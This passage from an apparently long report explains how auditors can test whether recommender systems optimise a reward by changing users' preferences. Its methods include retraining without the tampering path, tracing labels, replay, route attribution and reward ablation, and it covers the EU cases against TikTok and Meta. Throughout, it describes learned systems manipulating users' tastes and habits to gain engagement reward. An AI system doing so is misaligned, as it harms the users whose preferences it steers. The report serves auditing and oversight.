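5. The deployed policy and both sets of retrained policies choose notifications for the same sample of logged users.

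The definition counts a single differing recommendation as exploitation, which is too strict in practice because two training runs on the same reward rarely agree everywhere. The auditor should instead compare rates and check whether the gap between the two sets is larger than the variation within each. If launch tests also shaped the deployed version, the operator should repeat that tuning in both sets.

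These are three possible results for casual readers in the invented system:

| Deployed system sends a rumour | Retrained with the path | Retrained without it | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 12% | Most rumours depend on the reward from changed tastes |
| 90% | 88% | 86% | Rumours pay for some other reason |
| 90% | 35% | 12% | The simulation does not reproduce the deployed system, so the test is inconclusive |

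The retraining in step 3 helps the auditor detect a poor user model. If the model set the chance that a rumour converts a casual reader at 4 per cent instead of 10, converting readers would no longer benefit the system at γ = 0.9, and the system retrained with the path would send news of friends. The auditor would then get a result like the third row, and would know to distrust the model. An auditor who compared only the deployed system with the one trained without the path would mistake every flaw in the simulation for tampering.

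Comparing the deployed policy with one retrained at γ = 0 would be simpler but worse. A gap between the two could arise as easily because the deployed policy accounts for user fatigue as because it gains by changing users' tastes.

An experiment on real users cannot replace the simulation either, because it would need people who receive rumours for a month while their tastes develop as if they had received news of friends. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single step, experiments cannot identify these path-specific effects without further assumptions.

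Even a clear result in the first row would not show that the change is bad for anyone. Every number in the example could be the same if the rumours were language lessons and the followers had come to enjoy them.

### Field evidence that feeds change people

The strongest recent field evidence on attitudes comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned active US users of X (4,965 participants, according to Nature Asia, 2026) to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Some participants had previously used each feed, so the team could measure the effect of switching in either direction.

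*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* found that switching users to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved their opinions on current issues in a conservative direction. Participants became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, and the study detected no effect on partisanship. Part of the explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off.

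Because of this asymmetry, holdouts may mislead an auditor. Removing the ranking for people who have used it for years may show little difference because it has already changed whom they follow. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, summarised in *Opinion dynamics* (2025), altered existing users' feeds and did not find the predicted fall in polarised attitudes. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) makes the same point about networks of followed accounts, and adds that people in a trial affect one another. New users would make a better test, although people who had chosen the chronological feed, as in the X experiment, may not be typical.

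The X experiment measures how the feed affects users, but not whether the system has an incentive to change them. For that incentive to exist, changing users must lead to more reward. Engagement did rise, but it may have risen because the ranked posts were more interesting, regardless of any change in opinions. To test for the incentive, researchers would have to show both groups the same feed afterwards and see whether the people whose opinions had moved engaged more because of it. They would also have to know whether X's training gave the ranking credit for that extra engagement. X's published ranking scores each post separately by adding up predicted reactions to it, which makes a planned change of opinion unlikely, though retraining and launch decisions could still favour versions that happen to cause one.

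*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) comes a little closer to testing the second link. Participants installed a browser extension that either re-ranked their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds with one of five alternative algorithms or left them alone. The paper reports less polarisation without a loss of engagement. If polarised people were much more engaged, engagement would probably have fallen along with polarisation, so this is weak evidence against a large reward for polarising them. It is weak because the new posts may have been more engaging in themselves, which could have offset a loss.

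### Changed compared with what?

All of these methods compare users with how they would otherwise have been. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues defines influence as any departure from the way a person's preferences would develop under an "inaction policy", which always does nothing. It is hard to say what doing nothing would mean for a feed. A chronological feed favours people who post often, a random one favours whatever is most plentiful, and a person with no feed picks up tastes elsewhere. One objection is that preferences have no neutral baseline, so a measured shift reflects the auditor's choice of baseline as much as the system.

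A well-defined baseline can also be a bad standard. In one of the paper's examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would if the system turned him into a believer. His first exposure is worth −100 to him and each later one +100, so over more than two steps, a system that maximises his total satisfaction, judged at each step by his preferences at the time, will convert him. Judging everything by his initial preferences prevents that. But if Bob had been a believer from the start, the same rule would lead the system to keep him a believer, even if he later came to doubt. Judging by the preferences he would have developed without the system avoids this problem, but gives the system no credit for helping him improve on those preferences. The paper compares eight such standards and finds that each either permits influence that people may not want or is so cautious that in many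 cases it allows only inaction.

The objection has less force against the retraining test than against a verdict on the change, because the test's default doesn't have to be neutral or good. It removes the incentive as long as it is independent of what the system does. In the rumour example, every such default leads to the same choices, because today's notification then has no lasting effect. The default can matter once the model includes tiredness again, since the value of letting someone rest depends on how keen they will be later. An auditor can repeat the test with several defaults and report any conclusion that changes with the default.

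To reach a verdict, the 2022 paper treats the baselines as regions of trust. A large departure from them is a reason to investigate, though some departures will turn out to be harmless. The 2024 paper proposes a stricter standard: a policy is "unambiguously desirable" only if every version of a person that could result would judge it at least as good as inaction. An auditor could approximate this by asking casual readers whether they would want to become rumour followers, and followers whether they are glad they did. If followers are glad but casual readers object, the operator has to say whose view defines "long-term interest".

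An operator that doesn't choose a baseline still applies a standard. If its reward counts each visit as it happens, the operator is scoring each day by the preferences the user has that day, including any the system produced.

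## What inspection of code, training data and records adds

An auditor with inside access can read the reward code and see whether it counts each visit as it happens. But that code may not be the version in use, and a number labelled "visit" may not record visits. Even a correctly computed reward term may make no difference to what users receive. The auditor therefore traces the reward from the raw events to the system's choices, starting with the quickest checks because an early fault can make the slower ones pointless.

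### From raw event to label

For each term in the reward, the auditor traces an event on a user's phone to the label used in training. When a user opens the app, the event may pass through one program that removes duplicates and suspected bots, and another that matches it to an earlier decision and labels that decision 1 or 0. The auditor notes what each program discards, how long it waits for an event, and what it writes if none arrives.

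A fault in the matching program can change the objective while the reward formula stays the same. Suppose the invented operator's design document defines the reward as visits from any source, with γ = 0.9, but the matching program counts a visit only if the user tapped a notification. After a hold there is no notification to tap, so every hold gets a 0. If fresh users open the app through a notification with probability 0.35 and tired users with probability 0.15, sending to a tired user gains 0.15 today and loses 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.072 later, so the trained system sends to everyone. With the intended labels, it would hold for tired users, as someone who read only the formula and the discount factor would predict.

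An auditor can expose this quickly by drawing past decisions at random, recomputing each label from the raw events with separately written code, and comparing the results with the labels used in training. Fresh users visit 30 per cent of the time after a hold, so the raw events for 200 such holds would include about 60 visits, all labelled 0 in the training data.

If 300 recomputed labels all match, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of labels are wrong. But even that few errors could invalidate the claim about retention if they all concern people who deleted the app, so the auditor should draw a separate sample of lost users. At Kuaishou, such a sample would show what RLUR records for a user who never returns.

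### The version that users get

The auditor can confirm that the inspected files are the ones in use by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a single character in a file. The auditor computes hashes for the model and settings that the operator handed over, and checks them against those that the running system logged with each decision. The settings matter as much as the model because an operator such as Douyin can change a penalty weight without retraining.

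A large platform may run many versions of its recommender at once. Sigerson and colleagues report that large platforms run at least ten thousand experiments a year. If each lasted two weeks, about 380 would be running at any moment. The auditor needs to know how many decisions each version makes and should inspect enough versions to cover most decisions.

Comparing hashes still relies on the operator to log honestly. Replay is a stronger check, because the inspected version should reproduce the logged choices. If 3,000 randomly chosen replays all match, the true rate of mismatches is probably below 0.1 per cent. Some mismatches are innocent, for instance when a user has since deleted one of the posts that could have been shown. Mismatches deserve more attention if they cluster, for example among users who had been away for a week.

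It helps if some of the requests come from outside the operator's control. Volunteers can supply notifications from their phones, and the auditor can look each one up in the log. A notification missing from the log suggests that a second system, perhaps a marketing campaign, is also sending messages. This check works less well for holds, because they leave nothing on a phone to look up.

### Finding the stage that left an item out

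An auditor can replay a request with one part of the system switched off to test what that part contributes, but the result can mislead. A large recommender usually has several programs, called routes, that each fetch candidates in a different way. Another step merges their lists, and a ranker orders what remains. *FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines which part is responsible when a particular item appears or fails to appear. It begins with an "accountability contract", which specifies the disputed recommendation, the parts an auditor may switch off, the owner of each part, and the later stages that must run again after a change.

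In one example, nine routes each fetch up to 200 films for one user. The system merges the lists, keeps 200 films, ranks them and shows the top ten. *Mary Poppins* comes 15th, so the user doesn't see it. One route never fetched the film, and switching off that route alone leaves the film in 15th place. If the auditor switches off three other routes instead, the film still stays outside the top ten. Switching off all four lifts it to sixth, because the first route had been supporting films that competed with it for the 200 places.

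Li and colleagues therefore call a part responsible if it becomes decisive after some set of other changes that don't alter the outcome. The smaller that set, the greater the part's responsibility. They tested the method on 258,809 cases built from three public data sets of film ratings and purchases. At least one part was responsible in 4 to 16 per cent of cases. Switching off one part at a time found at most 7.45 per cent of the responsible parts, and only 0.36 per cent in the worst set-up.

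The merging method also mattered. Some pairs of methods gave the same outcome in more than 97 per cent of cases but still differed on the cause. When an item was missing under both methods, 21 to 54 per cent of the routes held responsible under either method were held responsible under only one. An auditor who replays requests with last month's merging rule could therefore reproduce the correct list but attribute a missing item to the wrong team.

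The study covered the routes and, in one set-up, the rule that allots places to them, but not the ranker. It also tested every combination of routes switched on or off, which is feasible for nine routes (512 combinations) but not for thirty (over a billion).

This kind of responsibility is causal, so finding that a route keeps a video out doesn't show what the route was trained to optimise. The method can still show the auditor which reward to inspect. For example, an operator might train its ranker on return visits and its routes on clicks. If the routes seldom fetch the videos that bring people back, the ranker's reward will have little effect on retention.

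### Training again without part of the reward

An auditor cannot tell from the finished policy, whatever inputs they try, whether the invented system was trained on the myopic reward or the far-sighted one, because both lead to the same sending rates. The reward acts during training, so the auditor needs the operator to remove one term from it, retrain on the same data by the same method, and run both versions on the same logged requests. Users never receive the retrained version's choices.

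The term had an effect if the choices differ more than they do between repeated runs on the original reward, as in the retraining test for tampering.

Removing one term at a time can fail for the same reason as switching off one route. Suppose a version of the invented system has γ = 0.9 and also subtracts 0.12 for every send. The table shows the advantage of sending over holding after the operator retrains with different parts of the objective removed.

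| Version | Fresh user | Tired user |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, with the charge | +0.006: send | −0.094: hold |
| γ = 0.9, no charge | +0.094: send | −0.006: hold |
| γ = 0, with the charge | +0.080: send | −0.020: hold |
| γ = 0, no charge | +0.200: send | +0.100: send |

Either the charge or a nonzero discount factor is enough to protect tired users. Removing the charge or setting the discount factor to zero therefore changes no choice unless the auditor does both. An auditor who tested the changes only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. The advantages are more informative than the choices, since the advantage for tired users moves from −0.094 to −0.006 when only the charge is removed. The auditor should ask for the estimated values or probabilities as well as the final actions.

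Changing the weight of a term in the objective shows how small a change would alter the system's behaviour. Here, raising the penalty from 0.12 to 0.13 would also stop notifications to fresh users.

The same approach could show whether RLUR learned to shorten absences or mainly to increase watch time, which can't be determined from Kuaishou's published figures. The operator would retrain it without the immediate rewards, then without the return times, then with neither the watch-time part nor the novelty bonus, and compare each version's eight ranking weights. If removing return times barely changes the weights but removing watch time changes them a lot, it would be hard to justify calling the system a retention optimiser.

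Retraining on old data can provide only limited evidence. The logs contain mostly choices that the old reward favoured, so a version trained on the new reward may have to extrapolate to other choices. If staff chose the weights through live tests, retraining alone also leaves out that tuning.

### What gradients add

Inside access can also include gradients, which show how much an output would change with a small change in each input. A gradient takes about as much computation as a few runs of the recommender. For a user history with 200 ratings, an auditor who can only change inputs and observe outputs would need 201 runs to get the same information, one with the original history and one for each altered rating.

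*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a gradient-based and a black-box method for computing its measures of user control. Each measure needs an intervention, an outcome and a rule that turns the outcome into a number. "Reachability" measures how far a user can raise the probability of being recommended a chosen item by changing their own ratings. "Stability" measures how little a user's recommendations change when other people change their ratings. The paper extends both measures to several rounds of recommendation, in which each new rating influences later recommendations.

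Kaplan and colleagues tested two ways of escaping a subject on TikTok, skipping and the "Not Interested" button. An auditor with access to the model's gradients could search for the change in user behaviour that works best. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, a standard matrix factorisation system, which describes each user and item by a short list of numbers, let users reach more items than a deep recurrent network did, but was less stable.

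Gradients of this kind describe how the finished policy responds to users, so they have the same weakness as the test account as evidence about the reward. They also fail at hard cut-offs such as "keep the best 200", where a tiny change in input usually makes no difference but occasionally makes a large one. In an audit of the objective, they may be most useful for finding informative cases. An auditor can take two versions retrained on different rewards, use gradients to search for the user histories on which they disagree most, and then check which version the deployed system resembles on those histories.

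### What X's published code allowed

X's releases show how much an outsider can learn from source code alone. In late March 2023, X, then called Twitter, published ranking code with notes that gave the weights for predicted reactions, but said it was not releasing its training data or trained model parameters. X's 2025 code left out the real weights. The notes to the 2026 rewrite name the reactions that count for and against a post.

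The 2023 release was more informative about priorities because readers could compare the weight on a reply with the weight on a like. But the weights described the system at only one date. The browser study of Twitter collected its feeds in February 2023, and nobody outside the company could confirm that the weights published the following month had produced those feeds.

An outsider who knows only which reactions count for and against a post, and not their weights, can still predict how some pairs of posts will rank. Post A should score higher than post B if it does at least as well on every predicted reaction and better on one that counts. With 15 unrelated predictions, this rule would rank about one pair in 16,000. It would rank more in practice because real predictions are related, but an outsider cannot compute those predictions without the trained model.

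Bekavac and Mayer could use the 2025 code to check the filters and the default multipliers, which is part of tracing the reward. The later checks need things that X did not publish with that code, including the live settings, logged requests and training data. An outsider could build a new system from the published design and train it on other data, but its choices would be weak evidence of what X's system chooses.

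### What the Digital Services Act lets an auditor demand

European law can give access to most of the missing material, though different people hold different powers.

| Power | Who can use it | What it could add to an audit of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly independent audit (Article 37) | A firm that the platform hires and pays | Code, records, test environments, answers from staff |
| Explanation of how a recommender works and how the platform tests it (Article 40) | The Commission or the responsible national authority | The intended reward, discount factor and launch metrics |
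| Access to data for research on systemic risks (Article 40) | Vetted researchers | Decision logs or experiment results, if the request covers them |
| Inspection of premises (Article 69) | The Commission | Copies of records, and explanations of algorithms on the spot |
| Orders to give access to databases and algorithms, and to keep documents (Article 72) | The Commission | Raw events for recomputing labels, and old versions for replay |

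The power to make a platform keep documents may be the most useful for auditing long-run objectives, because auditors cannot replay old models and logs that the operator has deleted on schedule. None of these provisions expressly mentions retraining a system on a different reward, but an auditor with access to a test environment could still ask for it.

No published audit report under the Act appears to have tested a recommender's objective. Auditors usually check the Article 27 disclosure instead. They can find each parameter that a platform lists in the code and report that the disclosure is accurate, regardless of how much weight the system gives each parameter.

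In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok and Meta do not give researchers adequate access to data, according to EUobserver's *TikTok and Meta breaching the DSA, EU Commission finds*. IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026) reports that the complaint against TikTok concerned public data. Better access to public posts would help outside researchers study what feeds deliver, but those posts contain no rewards or propensities.

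### The Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission has used its powers to inspect TikTok internally. In February 2026, it objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Digital Services*, 2026). It preliminarily found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. Some of these figures could count as success under a retention objective. The Commission wanted TikTok to adapt its recommender, among other changes. A TikTok spokesperson told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless".

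The case against Facebook and Instagram followed in July. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), the European Commission proposes remedies that include a "less engagement-oriented" recommender. Meta disagreed. According to Radio Svoboda's *Єврокомісія попередньо встановила, що соцмережі Meta «викликають звикання» й порушують закони ЄС*, a Meta spokesman said the findings did not properly consider the company's steps to protect teenagers and pointed to Instagram's teen accounts. Verfassungsblog's commentary *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Commission's position contestable.

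In both cases, investigators used the companies' risk reports, internal data and documents, along with answers to formal questions, published research and interviews with experts. The announcements don't mention replaying requests or retraining systems. The Commission didn't need to do either, because the Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their design. A platform that trains its recommender on viewing time could comply if its safeguards worked, while training on surveyed satisfaction wouldn't guarantee compliance.

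The Commission's findings of 6 November 2026 on TikTok come closest to naming an optimised signal, in this case viewing time. They concern "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps recommending similar videos, for instance about sadness or body image, to someone who has watched a few. The Commission found that the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of a user's choice to see less of something. According to the news agency Report, in *TikTok's algorithms deemed dangerous to mental health of EU users* (2026), the Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as an indicator for recommendations, rely more on explicit preferences and test its algorithm regularly. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials consider this the first time EU regulators have directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

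That claim is about how strongly two signals affect the feed. It does not show what TikTok trains the system to achieve, because viewing time can enter the system in several places.

| Where viewing time enters | What removing it there would change | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| The user's recorded history | The model no longer has past viewing times as an input | It can still predict viewing time from likes and searches, and rank by it |
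| The ranking score | Expected viewing time no longer raises a video's rank | Past viewing still helps to predict likes and comments |
| Launch decisions | Staff no longer keep a version because people watch for longer | The weights that they chose under the old metric |

The leaked 2021 formula included expected playtime in the score, and the same document listed time spent as one of two company metrics. This makes the second and third rows plausible for TikTok, though the document is five years old. Inspectors could test them by retraining the system with viewing time removed from each of these places and counting how often it then recommends several similar videos in a row.

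Kaplan and colleagues' results only partly fit the Commission's description. In their tests, pressing the button usually reduced videos on a subject more than skipping them did, even though the cloned accounts had just watched the videos. But those accounts pressed it every time. Someone who presses it once for every twenty similar videos they finish sends many more signals of interest, and the feed may well follow those.

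TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that they distort its platform's architecture, but the statement in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* does not identify an error. TikTok also said that it removes content promoting eating disorders or self-harm and offers a feed without personalisation, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Suchtgefahr* (2026). Removing that content does not address the findings, which cover repeated exposure to videos that TikTok permits. Only 0.2 per cent of users choose the feed without personalisation, according to an official cited in Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026). According to the same article, this was the fifth time the Commission had accused TikTok of breaking EU rules, and it had not yet fined the company.

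In its risk report for 2025, TikTok says that "dispersion" models prevent runs of similar videos on themes that can do harm through repetition, but the report does not measure their effect. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the report gives no limit on repetition and supports its rating of the remaining risk with figures for deleted videos, although dispersion deals with videos that stay up. The report also counts how many people use TikTok's control tools but does not show whether the tools change their feeds. TikTok could measure the effect of dispersion by replaying the same logged requests with it on and off and reporting how long the runs of similar videos become.

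Ten days after the findings, Dittmer (2026) argued in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that lasting reform needs binding rules on design. Such rules could ban a signal outright, so regulators would not have to prove what the old system optimised. They would still need inspection to check that the platform had removed the signal from training and launch decisions as well as from the list of inputs.

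### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Operators have a fair reason to keep some of this material secret. A spammer who knows the exact weight on replies can manufacture replies, and a competitor can copy a well-tuned reward. But an auditor can inspect the weights without publishing them. A public report could omit their values and still give the claim under test, the terms the operator removed, the number of runs and the change in choices. That would tell users far more than a list of inputs does.

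Li and colleagues mention cryptographic systems that can prove that an agreed audit calculation ran on particular data and models without revealing either. Such proofs could reassure an operator that distrusts the auditor and a public that distrusts the operator, but they can't show that the calculation was useful. In the four-row example above, a valid proof that one-at-a-time removal changed nothing would still be misleading.

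Privacy is a bigger obstacle for raw events than for code. A record of every time someone opens an app can reveal when they sleep and when they are unwell. However, label checks need only a few hundred or a few thousand records, and the auditor can examine them on the operator's machines with names removed. Deleted accounts are harder to handle, because the operator may have to erase the record that shows the person left. It could keep the decision, its propensity and the fact of the departure without any identifying details, but it has to plan for that before the audit.

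Tracing labels and replaying requests mostly takes staff time. Retraining costs more, and the number of runs grows quickly with the number of reward terms. With five terms, trying every combination takes 32 versions, or 160 runs with five random seeds each. Testing only the full reward and the versions missing one or two terms takes 80 runs. For a policy like RLUR's, which sets eight weights on top of existing prediction models, the operator can retrain the policy without retraining those large models. Where one large model does everything, a smaller copy may be all that anyone is willing to pay to train. The auditor should first check that this copy, trained on the full reward, makes roughly the same choices as the deployed system.
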